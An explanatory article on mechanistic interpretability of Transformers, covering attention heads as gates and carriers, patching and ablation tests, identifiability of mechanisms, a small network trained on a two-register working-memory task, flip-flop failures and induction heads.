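# Learned gates and routes in Transformers, and whether they can be identified from trained weights

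## What gates and routes are inside a Transformer, and how they are tested

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the token that actually comes next tends to get a high score. Training does not specify which parts of the network should pass information to which others, but researchers have reported many gates and routes inside trained networks. A gate is a part whose value controls how much of another signal gets through, or where the network takes that signal from. A route is the path along which information moves from one token position or component to another. These reports come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out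 from a network's internals how it computes its outputs. Finding something that looks like a gate is much easier than showing that the network uses it as one, and showing that no other explanation fits the same evidence is harder still.

### The residual stream and the attention head

At every token position a Transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector from a lookup table. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Since the components only ever add, the vector after the last layer is a plain sum:

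h_final = h_embedding + (outputs of all attention heads) + (outputs of all MLPs)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, bases its account of Transformer computation on this sum. The idea of the stream as a shared channel comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which developed it on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Both papers leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before a component reads it. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token.

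The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head typically works in 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces and never affect each other. A route from one component to another exists only if the second reads from a subspace that the first has written to.

The usual description of a head has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. Elhage and colleagues multiplied them together in pairs, which leaves two matrices with distinct jobs. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i, the position that receives, and xⱼ for an earlier position, or i itself, from which the head may take something. Then

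score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and d is the size of the head

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The second line is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The QK matrix determines which positions get large weights, and the OV matrix determines what the head copies from them. To show that the two can be studied separately, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which we run a model once, record every attention pattern A, and run the model again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. If the model has no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the switching in such a model happens in the attention patterns.

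### Attention as a gate

Suppose that a head at the last position can attend to two earlier tokens, with scores of 4 and 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 54.6/55.6 and 1/55.6, or about 0.98 and 0.02, so the head copies almost entirely from the first token. If the first token's key changes so that its score drops to 0, both weights become 0.5. If the score drops to −4, the weights swap. The change in the key has then closed one path and opened another, although the OV matrix and the content it would copy are the same as before. A change in the query can do this too, but it affects the scores one position gives to all the tokens before it, whereas a change in a key affects the score every later position gives to that one token.

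A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot switch off by setting them all to zero. Reducing the weight on one token increases the weight on others, and the head contributes almost nothing only if its weight falls on tokens from which the OV matrix copies almost nothing.

Within one attention head, the QK matrix and the softmax act as a gate, which controls a signal, and the OV matrix acts as a carrier, which transports it. Gates and carriers produce different experimental results, and a researcher who finds the carrier may mistake it for the gate.

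Engineers build some gates into the architecture. Barez and colleagues mention the gated MLPs in the Llama 3 models and the mixture-of-experts design in DeepSeek-V3, in which an expert router picks the sub-networks that process a token. Attention is partly designed and partly learned. Every head multiplies by A(i, j) by design, but a head might learn during training to pass on an animal only if its owner's name has just come up. A gate is learned if its condition is in the trained weights rather than specified by a designer.

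Conditions of this kind usually need more than one head. An earlier head writes something into the stream and a later head reads it, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. In query composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries, through xᵢ in the score. In key composition, it enters the keys, through xⱼ. Both change where the later head attends. In value composition, the output enters through xⱼ in the last formula, which changes what the later head moves without changing its attention pattern. Two heads joined by value composition behave like one longer carrier whose OV matrix is the product of theirs. Query and key composition can't be reduced in this way, and they allow one attention head to act as a gate on another. Researchers estimate the strength of all these connections directly from the weights, using a composition score.

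### Four tests on an invented network

The standard tests are easiest to compare on a case in which the mechanism is known because somebody made it up. Take two prompts that differ in one name:

"Ann has a cat. Bob has a dog. Ann's pet is a"

"Ann has a cat. Bob has a dog. Bob's pet is a"

The invented network outputs "cat" on the Ann prompt and "dog" on the Bob prompt, using three heads. The tag head writes the owner's name into the stream at each animal's position. The name head copies the name in the last sentence to the last position. The copy head, in a later layer, forms its query from that name and its keys from the tags. Its score is 4 where name and tag agree and 0 where they do not, and all other tokens score so low that they get almost no attention. The matching animal therefore gets about 0.98 of the attention and the other animal about 0.02. The copy head's OV matrix raises the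 logit of the animal the head attends to. Full attention to "cat" would put the logit of "cat" 3 points above that of "dog", and full attention to "dog" would do the reverse. The logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog" is then 3 × (0.98 − 0.02), or about 2.9, on the Ann prompt and about −2.9 on the Bob prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this logit difference to probabilities or accuracy in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based on their own practice. One reason is that it is close to linear in the residual stream. This makes direct logit attribution possible, the test that takes the least computation, in which the researcher splits the logit difference into the parts that each component adds directly. The related logit lens, described in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024),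 applies the unembedding to an intermediate vector to see which tokens get the highest logits. In the invented network, attribution credits the copy head with the whole 2.9 and the other two heads with nothing. It finds the carrier but misses the name head, which the network needs to tell the two questions apart, because that head adds nothing directly to either logit.

Ablation removes a component's output or replaces it with zero or an average. If the tag head or the name head writes zeros, no name matches any tag, so both animals score 0, the weights become 0.5 each and the logit difference falls to 0. The difference is also 0 if the copy head writes zeros. All three heads matter, but the test gives the same result for each. Ablating a head with a more general role, such as signalling that a noun should come next, would also change the result. Zero ablation may give later layers an input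 they never received at that point during training, a problem that is milder with an average. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for patching experiments, warns that zero ablation puts a model outside its normal range by construction.

Activation patching takes the replacement from another prompt. The researcher runs the network on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites one component's output with the saved one. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions. Noising puts activations from the corrupted prompt (here the Bob prompt) into the clean run to see what breaks. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores the answer. The first row below gives each head's share of the logit difference, and the other rows give the logit difference after the intervention.

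| Test | Tag head | Name head | Copy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution, Ann prompt | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Ablation with zeros, Ann prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising: Bob activations into the Ann prompt | 2.9 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Denoising: Ann activations into the Bob prompt | −2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Patching now detects the name head but no longer detects the tag head. The tag head writes its output at the two animals, which come before the word that differs between the prompts. In a language model of this type, a position receives nothing from later ones, so the saved and overwritten values are identical. Patching finds components that deal with the difference between two prompts and misses whatever both prompts share. Detecting the tag head requires a pair that differs in who owns what, for instance with the names swapped in the first two sentences.

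Researchers often report a patch's effect as the change it produces divided by the full difference between the two unpatched runs, a ratio that Barez and colleagues call counterfactual effect recovery. For the name head, this ratio is (2.9 + 2.9)/(2.9 + 2.9) = 1. The ratio can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so it is not a percentage, and it becomes erratic when the two runs hardly differ.

### Necessity and sufficiency

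Noising tests whether a signal is necessary, by checking if the behaviour weakens without it, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, by checking if the behaviour appears when the signal is put in. The two tests agree in the table, but they can differ, as a third prompt shows: "Cal has a cat. Dee has a dog. Eve's pet is a". No tag matches the name, and the logit difference is 0. Patching in the name head's output from the Ann prompt changes nothing, because no animal carries the tag "Ann", and patching in only the tag head's output also changes nothing. Patching in both restores the difference to 2.9. In the Ann prompt, replacing either head's output with its neutral output is enough to break the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an AND circuit, where noising finds every part but denoising one part at a time does not.

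They pair it with the OR circuit, where the opposite holds. If the invented network has a second name head that does the same as the first, a match scores 8 instead of 4, the weight on "cat" is 0.9997, and the logit difference is 3.0. Ablating either name head lowers the score to 4 but the logit difference only to 2.9. From that result alone, both heads would seem unimportant. Some heads in real networks also take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that this backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing.

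"Sufficient" also has two meanings, which papers do not always distinguish. In the first, a component is sufficient if denoising it restores the right answer, as it did completely for the copy head. The second is a score defined by Barez and colleagues, the fraction of the original performance that survives when the component stays active and everything outside it gets reference values. The copy head scores 0 because, without names and tags, it splits its attention evenly. It looked sufficient under denoising because its patched output came from a run in which the other two heads were working normally. The survey's necessity score, the fraction of performance lost under ablation, is 1 for each of the three heads.

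### Paths, circuits and faithfulness

Patching the name head changes what every later component receives from it, so we can't tell from the flip from 2.9 to −2.9 which of them matters. Path patching restricts the swap to the connection between one sender and one receiver. The researcher gives the Bob version of the name head's output only to the copy head's query, and everything else receives the Ann version. If the answer still flips, the name head acts on the copy head's gate. If it flips only when the swapped output goes to the copy head's values, the name head supplies part of the content. Of the four tests, this one most directly distinguishes a gate from a carrier.

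Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to whole hypotheses. A hypothesis is a list of paths from input to output that are supposed to matter. The researcher feeds the original prompt through those paths and another prompt through all the rest, then measures how far, on average, the output moves from that of the untouched network. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this average error to the error when no path counts as important. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caution that localisation shows which parts matter but not what they compute, and that a result for one dataset may not hold for another. A good average can also hide inputs on which the hypothesis is badly wrong, perhaps because the network handles them by a different mechanism.

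A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when it runs on its own; *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual measure in circuit benchmarks. The three invented heads together are perfectly faithful on the Ann and Bob prompts, and they would remain so with any harmless fourth head added, since faithfulness does not require the circuit to be small. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the network can lower the logit of the wrong answer and so look like a partial recovery.

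No single test is enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to prompts that were not used to find the circuit. Meeting this standard is a reasonable basis for saying that a circuit takes part in a behaviour, but it may not rule out rival circuits.

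### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, together with the modelling assumptions, allow only one set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the term to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards for validity. They tested the usual standards on networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and found that more than one passed.

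Having several such explanations is not always a problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the same circuit can be described at several levels of detail, and that the circuit is trivially a description of itself. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour in the same kind of terms and still name different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. Incompatible explanations of a gate would disagree about what opens it or where it is.

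How much room for dispute remains depends on the evidence, and it helps to ask separately what behaviour, interventions and weights determine.

A network's answers alone may not show where its gate is. A second network could have one head that always copies the first animal to the last position and another that always copies the second, with an MLP that reads the name and cancels the animal that does not fit. It would give the same answers to the Ann and Bob prompts as the first network, but its gate would be in the MLP, and its attention patterns would stay the same from prompt to prompt. More prompts might reveal a difference between the two networks, but even unlimited prompts cannot always determine a network's parameters. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that in an attention layer with several heads, different parameters can compute exactly the same function.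 The proof uses heads with identical attention matrices. Because their outputs are added together, part of one head's contribution can be moved to another without changing the total. A layer with a single head does not have this ambiguity.

Interventions can distinguish the two invented networks. Path patching from the name head into the queries of the copying heads flips the answer in the first network but leaves it unchanged in the second. The conclusions still depend on the prompts, the components chosen for patching and the hypothesis under test. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that each matched the same network perfectly under interventions on its internal states.

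The weights fix what the network computes on every possible input, but they are hard to interpret. A QK matrix determines the score that any two vectors would get, but not which vectors reach the head on real text. Size is another obstacle, since Elhage and colleagues put a fully expanded OV matrix at about 2.5 billion entries for a one-layer model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They add that a head may have a weight of zero for some role only because another head already fills it.

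The individual weights are not unique either. Rotating a head's query and key matrices together, or doubling one and halving the other, leaves their product W_QK unchanged. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts D² undetermined degrees of freedom among the 2DE query and key weights of a head of size D in a stream of size E. With D = 64 and E = 768, that is 4,096 out of 98,304, or about 4 percent; for a head as wide as the stream, it would be half. This is a good reason to analyse the QK and OV matrices rather than interpret single entries of W_Q or W_K. Elhage and colleagues note that the stream itself can also be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, provided every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match.

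*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) aims to determine exactly when two sets of parameters for a single multi-head attention mechanism define the same function. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) lists this question as an open problem for deep networks with ordinary, non-linear attention.

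## A small Transformer that learned to gate two memory registers

In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) looked for gates learned in training, unlike the hand-designed gates of the invented network in the previous section. They trained a very small Transformer on a task that psychologists use to study working memory, the small store where people keep what they need at the moment. Then they used path patching to find which parts of the network controlled what it retrieved.

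### Input and output gates in working memory

The task comes from research on PBWM (prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory), a computer model of how the brain manages working memory. PBWM keeps items in separate groups of simulated prefrontal neurons, which work like addresses. Simulated basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, operate gates on these addresses, and dopamine signals reinforce the gate settings that lead to correct answers. An input gate controls whether a new item enters memory and at which address. An output gate controls which stored item affects the next decision. Chatham, Frank and Badre (2014), in *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory*, argued that an output gate would be useful because people hold more in memory than matters for their behaviour at any one time.

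*Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* describes the original reference-back task. A person sees the letter X or O in a red or blue frame and indicates whether it matches the letter in the last red frame. If the current frame is red, the person must also remember the new letter in place of the old one. *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* (Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank, 2021) extended the task to two categories, letters and symbols, with one item of each in memory. A red frame now requires the person to replace one item while keeping the other, and every comparison involves only one of the two. Participants responded more slowly when either demand changed from one trial to the next, as PBWM predicts.

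### One sequence, step by step

Traylor and colleagues turned the two-category task into text. Each step consists of four tokens: an instruction (store or ignore), a register (Reg0 or Reg1), a symbol and an answer. The answer is "same" if the symbol matches what the register holds at that moment, and "different" otherwise. Only then does the instruction take effect, although it comes first in the text. In an example that Traylor and colleagues give, Reg0 starts with Sym4 and Reg1 with Sym3:

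| Step | Input | Correct answer | Reg0 afterwards | Reg1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store Reg0 Sym5 | different | Sym5 | Sym3 |
| 2 | store Reg1 Sym3 | same | Sym5 | Sym3 |
| 3 | ignore Reg1 Sym4 | different | Sym5 | Sym3 |
| 4 | ignore Reg0 Sym5 | same | Sym5 | Sym3 |

In step 1, Sym5 does not match Sym4, so the answer is "different", and Sym5 then replaces Sym4 in Reg0. Step 2 stores a symbol that the register already holds. In step 3, the network must compare Sym4 with the contents of Reg1 without storing Sym4. The answer in step 4 depends on step 1 but not on steps 2 and 3. If step 1 had been an ignore step, Reg0 would still hold Sym4 and the last answer would be "different".

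Each sequence has ten answers, about two thirds of them "different", so a network that always answers "different" scores 66 percent. The best shortcut that Traylor and colleagues tried was to answer "same" whenever any earlier step had stored that symbol in that register. It scores 80 percent but fails when a later step has overwritten the symbol. To do much better, a network has to find the most recent store instruction for the right register.

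### What the two layers do

The network has two layers with two attention heads each, and no MLPs or layer normalisation. Traylor and colleagues trained it for 60 passes over 100,000 sequences, and only its predictions of the answers counted toward the training loss. They chose a version that got every answer right on 1,000 new sequences.

Layer 0, the first of the two layers, gathers each step into one vector. At the symbol's position, the layer's heads put 85.8 percent of their attention on the relevant tokens of the same step, so the vector there carries the instruction, the register and the symbol together. When the network has to answer, the heads in layer 1 put 70.2 percent of their attention on the step that last stored something in the register in question. Layer 1 computes both the keys at the earlier steps and the query at the current step from layer 0's output.

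Steps with a store instruction received 86.8 percent of layer 1's attention, and steps with an ignore instruction received 0.4 percent. Steps with the correct register received 92.5 percent, and steps with the other register received 3.3 percent. The two pairs have different totals, so they can't be parts of one breakdown, but they suggest that the keys carry both the instruction and the register.

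To test this, Traylor and colleagues patched the outputs of layer 0 heads into layer 1 heads, choosing whether each swapped output reached the keys or the query. For the input gate, they changed "store" to "ignore" in the step that the network needed (step 1 in the example, when the network answers step 4) and let the change reach only that step's keys. Attention moved away from the step in every test case. The same happened when they changed the register in that step. When they changed the register in an older step, whose symbol a later step had already replaced, attention did not move.

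To test the output gate, they changed the register in the current step and let the change reach only the query. Before the change, 74.1 percent of the attention was on the original step. Afterward, attention moved to the step that last stored something in the other register, and the answer changed to fit the new symbol in every case. No change to the query made the heads attend to an ignored step. The keys therefore determine whether the network can retrieve a step and under which register, while the query determines which register the network reads.

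This account leaves out the comparison between the current symbol and the stored one. The network retrieves the stored symbol in its last layer, and after that there is only a linear readout. Suppose that the current symbol adds an amount c to the score for "same", and the retrieved symbol adds an amount s. For two symbols A and B, the network would need

c(A) + s(A) > 0 and c(B) + s(B) > 0

c(A) + s(B) < 0 and c(B) + s(A) < 0

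The first line adds up to a positive sum for all four amounts, and the second adds up to a negative sum for the same four, so no values can satisfy both. Some attention weight must therefore vary with the symbols. Traylor and colleagues found that patching a different current symbol into the query left attention unchanged. But their patches started from the heads of layer 0, and the symbol also reaches the query directly from its embedding, so the comparison may well use that path. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, studied one-layer Transformers on the N-back task, which asks whether a letter matches the one N positions earlier. Those networks attended to the earlier letter by different amounts for matches and non-matches, and the answer depended on that difference. The evidence for the two gates does not depend on how the comparison works, but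 the circuit as described could not do the task by itself.

### Twenty more networks

Traylor and colleagues then trained 20 more networks with the same data and settings but different random starting weights. Five got every test answer right. The other 15 scored between 94 and 99.99 percent (one mistake in 10,000 answers), with a mean of 97.72.

The researchers then ran two patching tests on all 20 networks. One changed "store" to "ignore" for the keys alone, and the other swapped the register for the query alone. They used only examples in which the change should reverse the answer, and scored each network by how often it did. Three of the five perfect networks reached 100 percent on both tests less than halfway through training. Many of the other 15 did badly, with scores as low as 49 percent. Traylor and colleagues infer that these networks may use some other strategy, perhaps a brittle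 one.

So near-perfect accuracy did not show whether a network had the same gates as the first one studied. (The later section on bracket matching has clearer examples of different algorithms with equal accuracy.) The evidence is weaker for the further conclusion that a failed patching test means the gate is missing.

The network studied in detail stored its information twice. Layer 0 gathered each step at the symbol and again at the answer token that follows it. Traylor and colleagues call this a quirk of training that does not affect their analysis, and the perfect patching results support them for that network. But another network might rely more on the second copy. If a patch changed only the key at the symbol, the key at the answer token would still mark the step as stored, and the heads could retrieve it from there. The network would then fail the test even though it gates its memory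 by keys. This is the OR circuit described in the previous section, and backup heads cause the same problem in larger models.

A patch with no effect would score close to 0, not 50 percent, because every example should reverse the answer. This patch reversed 49 percent of the answers, so it affected something the network uses. Perhaps the keys carry part of the signal and another route carries the rest. Alternatively, the patch may merely disrupt retrieval, causing the network to default to "different". That answer would be right for half of the examples if both kinds of reversal are equally common.

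Patching the keys at the symbol and the answer token together would help to distinguish networks with two copies, which should then pass, from networks without the gate, which should still fail. In many of the networks, the training loss fell sharply as the patching scores rose, which suggests, indirectly, that the gate contributes a lot to solving the task where it forms. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory*, an extended manuscript on the same networks, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) still list as an open question how the non-gating networks solve the task.

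### Training data that call for a gate

Every attention head has keys and queries, so the architecture alone might produce this kind of gating. Soni and colleagues tested this with easier versions of the task. In one version, each register had its own set of symbols, and ignored symbols came from a third set. A network could then learn which symbols to ignore without reading the instruction, and it never had to distinguish between the same symbol in two registers. In another version, the registers still had separate symbols, but an ignored symbol could come from either set, so the network needed to read the instruction again.

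They also tested whether networks could handle pairings of symbol and register that were absent from training. The table's two middle columns give the patching test results, and the last two give accuracy on a challenge set that mixed familiar and new pairings.

| Training data | Input gate | Output gate | Familiar pairings | New pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared symbols, 5% held out | yes | yes | 99.8% | 99.7% |
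| Shared symbols, 60% held out | yes | yes | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Separate symbols, instruction needed | yes | no | 94.6% | 77.2% |
| Separate symbols, instruction not needed | no | no | 80.8% | 88.6% |

The patching results are fairly good evidence against the suspicion, because the architecture is the same in all four rows and each gate appears only where the data require it. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that gating itself improves generalisation, because the networks differ in their training data as well as in their mechanism. A network that has only seen separate symbol sets might make errors on a new pairing whatever its mechanism, because the pairing breaks a rule that held throughout training. It would be better to take networks trained on the same data, such as the 20 above, and compare those that pass the patching tests with those that fail.

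A third register made the task surprisingly hard for a network that can attend to its whole input. Accuracy levelled off at 95.4 percent, and doubling the training made little difference. Networks that had first learned the two-register task passed 95 percent within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Training first on the version with separate symbols helped much less. Soni and colleagues take this as support for the theory that human working memory is limited partly by the difficulty of learning to manage several items, and not only by a lack of space.

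### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The word "frontostriatal" in the paper's title refers to the loops between the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia that PBWM simulates. The comparison works reasonably well at the level of function. Because a position receives nothing from later ones, a step's keys set its input gate before a later query selects a register. PBWM divides the work between its input and output gates in the same way.

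In PBWM a new item replaces the old one at its address, whereas the Transformer keeps both. When a second store instruction for Reg0 comes in, the key of the earlier one still marks it as a stored item in Reg0, and that key can no longer change. Each time the network answers a question, its heads have to search again and favour the more recent of the two valid keys. A psychologist would call the result of this search the contents of Reg0.

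*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) objects more generally that ordinary attention has no separable equivalent of the basal ganglia gate, because the same operation ranks and retrieves items. Soni and colleagues accept that keys and queries always work together. They reply that input and output gating in the brain also depend on each other, since an item must enter memory before it can be recalled, and that patching keys has different effects from patching queries. The patching results are good evidence for two distinct signals, but they don't show a separate control circuit that can withhold or release an item, which is needed to answer the objection.

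The two models also learn differently. PBWM adjusts its gates through simulated dopamine signals, whereas the Transformer adjusts all of its weights to reduce prediction error and needed six million training examples. The comparison supports the idea that two very different learning systems can arrive at a similar division of labour when a task requires independent control over storing and retrieving, but it gives no reason to think that the brain computes anything like attention weights.

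### Longer sequences and the flip-flop task

Traylor and colleagues did not test whether the gates work on sequences unlike those in training. An earlier study of a simpler memory task, *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023), gives reason to doubt that they do. Its task uses a single register that holds one bit. The input is a series of write, ignore and read instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After a read instruction, the network has to repeat the bit from the last write. For example, the next token after "w 0 i 1 i 0 r" is 0.

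They trained Transformers on sequences of 512 tokens in which 80 percent of the instructions were ignore. The networks could look perfect on new sequences of this kind. The researchers then tested them on sequences with 98 percent ignore instructions, which puts long gaps between a write and the read that depends on it, and on sequences with 10 percent, which puts many outdated writes close together. Their standard network, with six layers and 19 million parameters, made sporadic errors in both tests. The number of errors varied greatly with the random starting weights and even within a single training run. An LSTM, an older type of network with built-in gates, was trained on a twentieth as much data and made no errors in any of 100 runs.

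Part of the reason is the softmax. If the score of the right step exceeds that of each of K other steps by Δ, its attention weight is 1/(1 + K e^(−Δ)). For an invented Δ of 5, the weight is 0.94 with nine other steps and 0.37 with 250. A step whose gate is closed therefore still gets a little attention, and these small weights add up over many steps. The 0.4 percent for ignored steps comes from sequences of ten steps and may not hold for longer ones.

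Liu and colleagues cut errors about tenfold by adding a training penalty on diffuse attention, but some of the resulting heads concentrated their attention on the wrong write instruction. Across more than 10,000 networks with various designs and settings, they found no reliable fix except training on the rare kinds of sequence, and even then only 6 of 25 runs were free of detected errors. They also warn that trained networks generally do not implement an algorithm in its ideal or minimal form, which makes it harder to read the mechanism from attention patterns.

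Two years later, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, compared nine versions of attention on the flip-flop task. All nine got 100 percent of sequences right when the test data resembled the training data. On the unusual sequences they came apart:

| How the network handles position | Many writes | Few writes |
|---|---|---|
| No position information added | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| Learned embedding for each position | 27.4% | 90.6% |
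| Rotation of queries and keys | 100% | 72.8% |
| TRA | 100% | 100% |

The network of Traylor and colleagues also adds an embedding for each position, though it is smaller and solves a different task. Opper and colleagues attribute the failures to the way attention combines content with position. To find the latest write, a head must discard everything that is not a write and then pick the nearest of what remains. But ordinary attention adds a content score to a distance score, and at unfamiliar distances one can outweigh the other. Their alternative, threshold relative attention (TRA), removes every key whose content score is not above zero and counts distance only among the remaining keys. In effect, it lets an input gate close completely. The result fits their explanation, though it does not show that each of the other designs failed for this reason.

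### Memory in other trained Transformers

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports a related mechanism in a Transformer trained to trace a variable back to its value in synthetic 17-line programs. Interventions on its activations indicated that it used the residual stream as addressable memory, and that specialised attention heads tracked the assignments by routing information between positions.

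Gong's main experiments test 15 pretrained language models, from three families released between 2019 and 2024, on the N-back task. These models can attend to the right item and still answer wrongly. Gong used activation patching to find the five most important heads in each model, then looked at misses, where a model failed to report a true match. The heads attended to something other than the right item on only 16, 7 and 8 percent of the misses at N = 2, 3 and 4. In false alarms where the same letter had appeared one position too early or too late, however, the heads had usually attended to that neighbouring letter. Even then, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations recognised 95 percent of these errors as near misses at N = 2, so the information about position was available to later layers.

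Interventions also suggest that competing content causes many of the errors, even when attention favors the right position. Gong sharpened the attention of the top three heads, which raised sensitivity (the separation between responses to matches and non-matches, in units of their spread) by a median of at most 0.05. Halving the information about letter identity at all positions except the right one raised it by a median of 0.60, and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. This second intervention requires knowing the right position in advance, so it works as a test but not as a repair. A large attention share on the correct item is therefore weak evidence about how a network uses that item. This applies to the 70.2 percent share in the two-register network, where the patching results provide most of the evidence.

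## Induction heads: attention that copies what followed last time

Induction heads form in Transformers trained on ordinary text, whereas the two-register network learned its gates on a task designed to call for them. An induction head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's logit. If a text has already mentioned "Dursley", which one tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head makes "ley" more likely after the next "urs". Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021 in models with two layers and no MLPs. The models were small enough that they could follow the route through the weights.

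### Two heads in two layers

In the sequence A B C A, where each letter is a token, the induction head at the last position should attend to B, but the token B alone doesn't show that it came after A. A previous-token head in the first layer adds this information by attending from each position to the one before and copying the token there into the residual stream. The induction head, in the second layer, forms its query from the current token and its keys from these copies. The table uses an invented score of 5 for a match and 0 for everything else.

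| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Copy from the previous-token head | none | A | B | C |
| Score from position 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The OV matrix of the induction head then raises the logit of B. This is key composition, because the previous-token head is a carrier of information that opens the induction head's gate. Direct logit attribution would miss the previous-token head if its only effect were on those keys. Elhage and colleagues add that anyone who looked only at attention patterns would misunderstand what it does.

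A one-layer model cannot do this. Its attention score for B depends only on B, the current token and their positions, so the token before B has no influence on it. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the start of the text, from which it copies very little. The rule does not depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues fed their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually follow each other could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

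### Multiplying the weights through to the vocabulary

The rows and columns of a QK or OV matrix stand for directions in the residual stream, which have no obvious meaning. Elhage and colleagues made them readable by multiplying in the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U. For a head in a one-layer model, this gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

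attention table = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

output table = W_U W_OV W_E

The first table gives the score between any current token and any earlier token. The second gives the change in every logit if the head attends fully to a given token. Together they contain patterns such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", in which an earlier word and the current word make a third more likely. They also predict mistakes, because the output table does not depend on the current token. A head that promotes both phrases must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

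For an induction head the attention table has to include the detour through the previous-token head:

match table = W_Eᵀ W_QK(induction) W_OV(previous) W_E

copy table = W_U W_OV(induction) W_E

If the account is right, the match table should give high scores to pairs of identical tokens, and the copy table should raise the logit of the token the head attends to. Both tables should therefore tend to map a token to itself. The tables are too large to check entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. In the copy table, a positive λ means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. Copying requires positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. In the two-layer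 model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables.

The result supports Elhage and colleagues' account, although they considered whether it was circular because they had chosen the heads for their strong key composition. Strong key composition could have occurred with eigenvalues of either sign, and it implies nothing about the copy table.

The test does not prove copying. In a hypothetical two-token vocabulary, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Positive eigenvalues guarantee only that the diagonal sums to a positive number, so tokens raise their own logits on average.

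Elhage and colleagues later corrected their diagram of the connections between heads because a bug in their software had hidden some of the composition. The corrected diagram still shows the link from the previous-token head to the induction heads, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### How much of the behaviour the simple circuit explains

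A post on the Alignment Forum, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested the simple explanation on another two-layer attention-only model. Causal scrubbing is like path patching applied to a whole hypothesis. It feeds a different text through every part of the model that should be irrelevant if the hypothesis is true. The post used texts ending in tokens for which induction tends to help. Giving the two induction heads a different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the post scored each hypothesis by how much of that gap it closed.

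| What the induction heads may use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Values from token embeddings only | 90% |
| Keys from the previous-token head only | 79% |
| Queries from the current token's embedding only | 51% |
| All three restrictions together | 35% |

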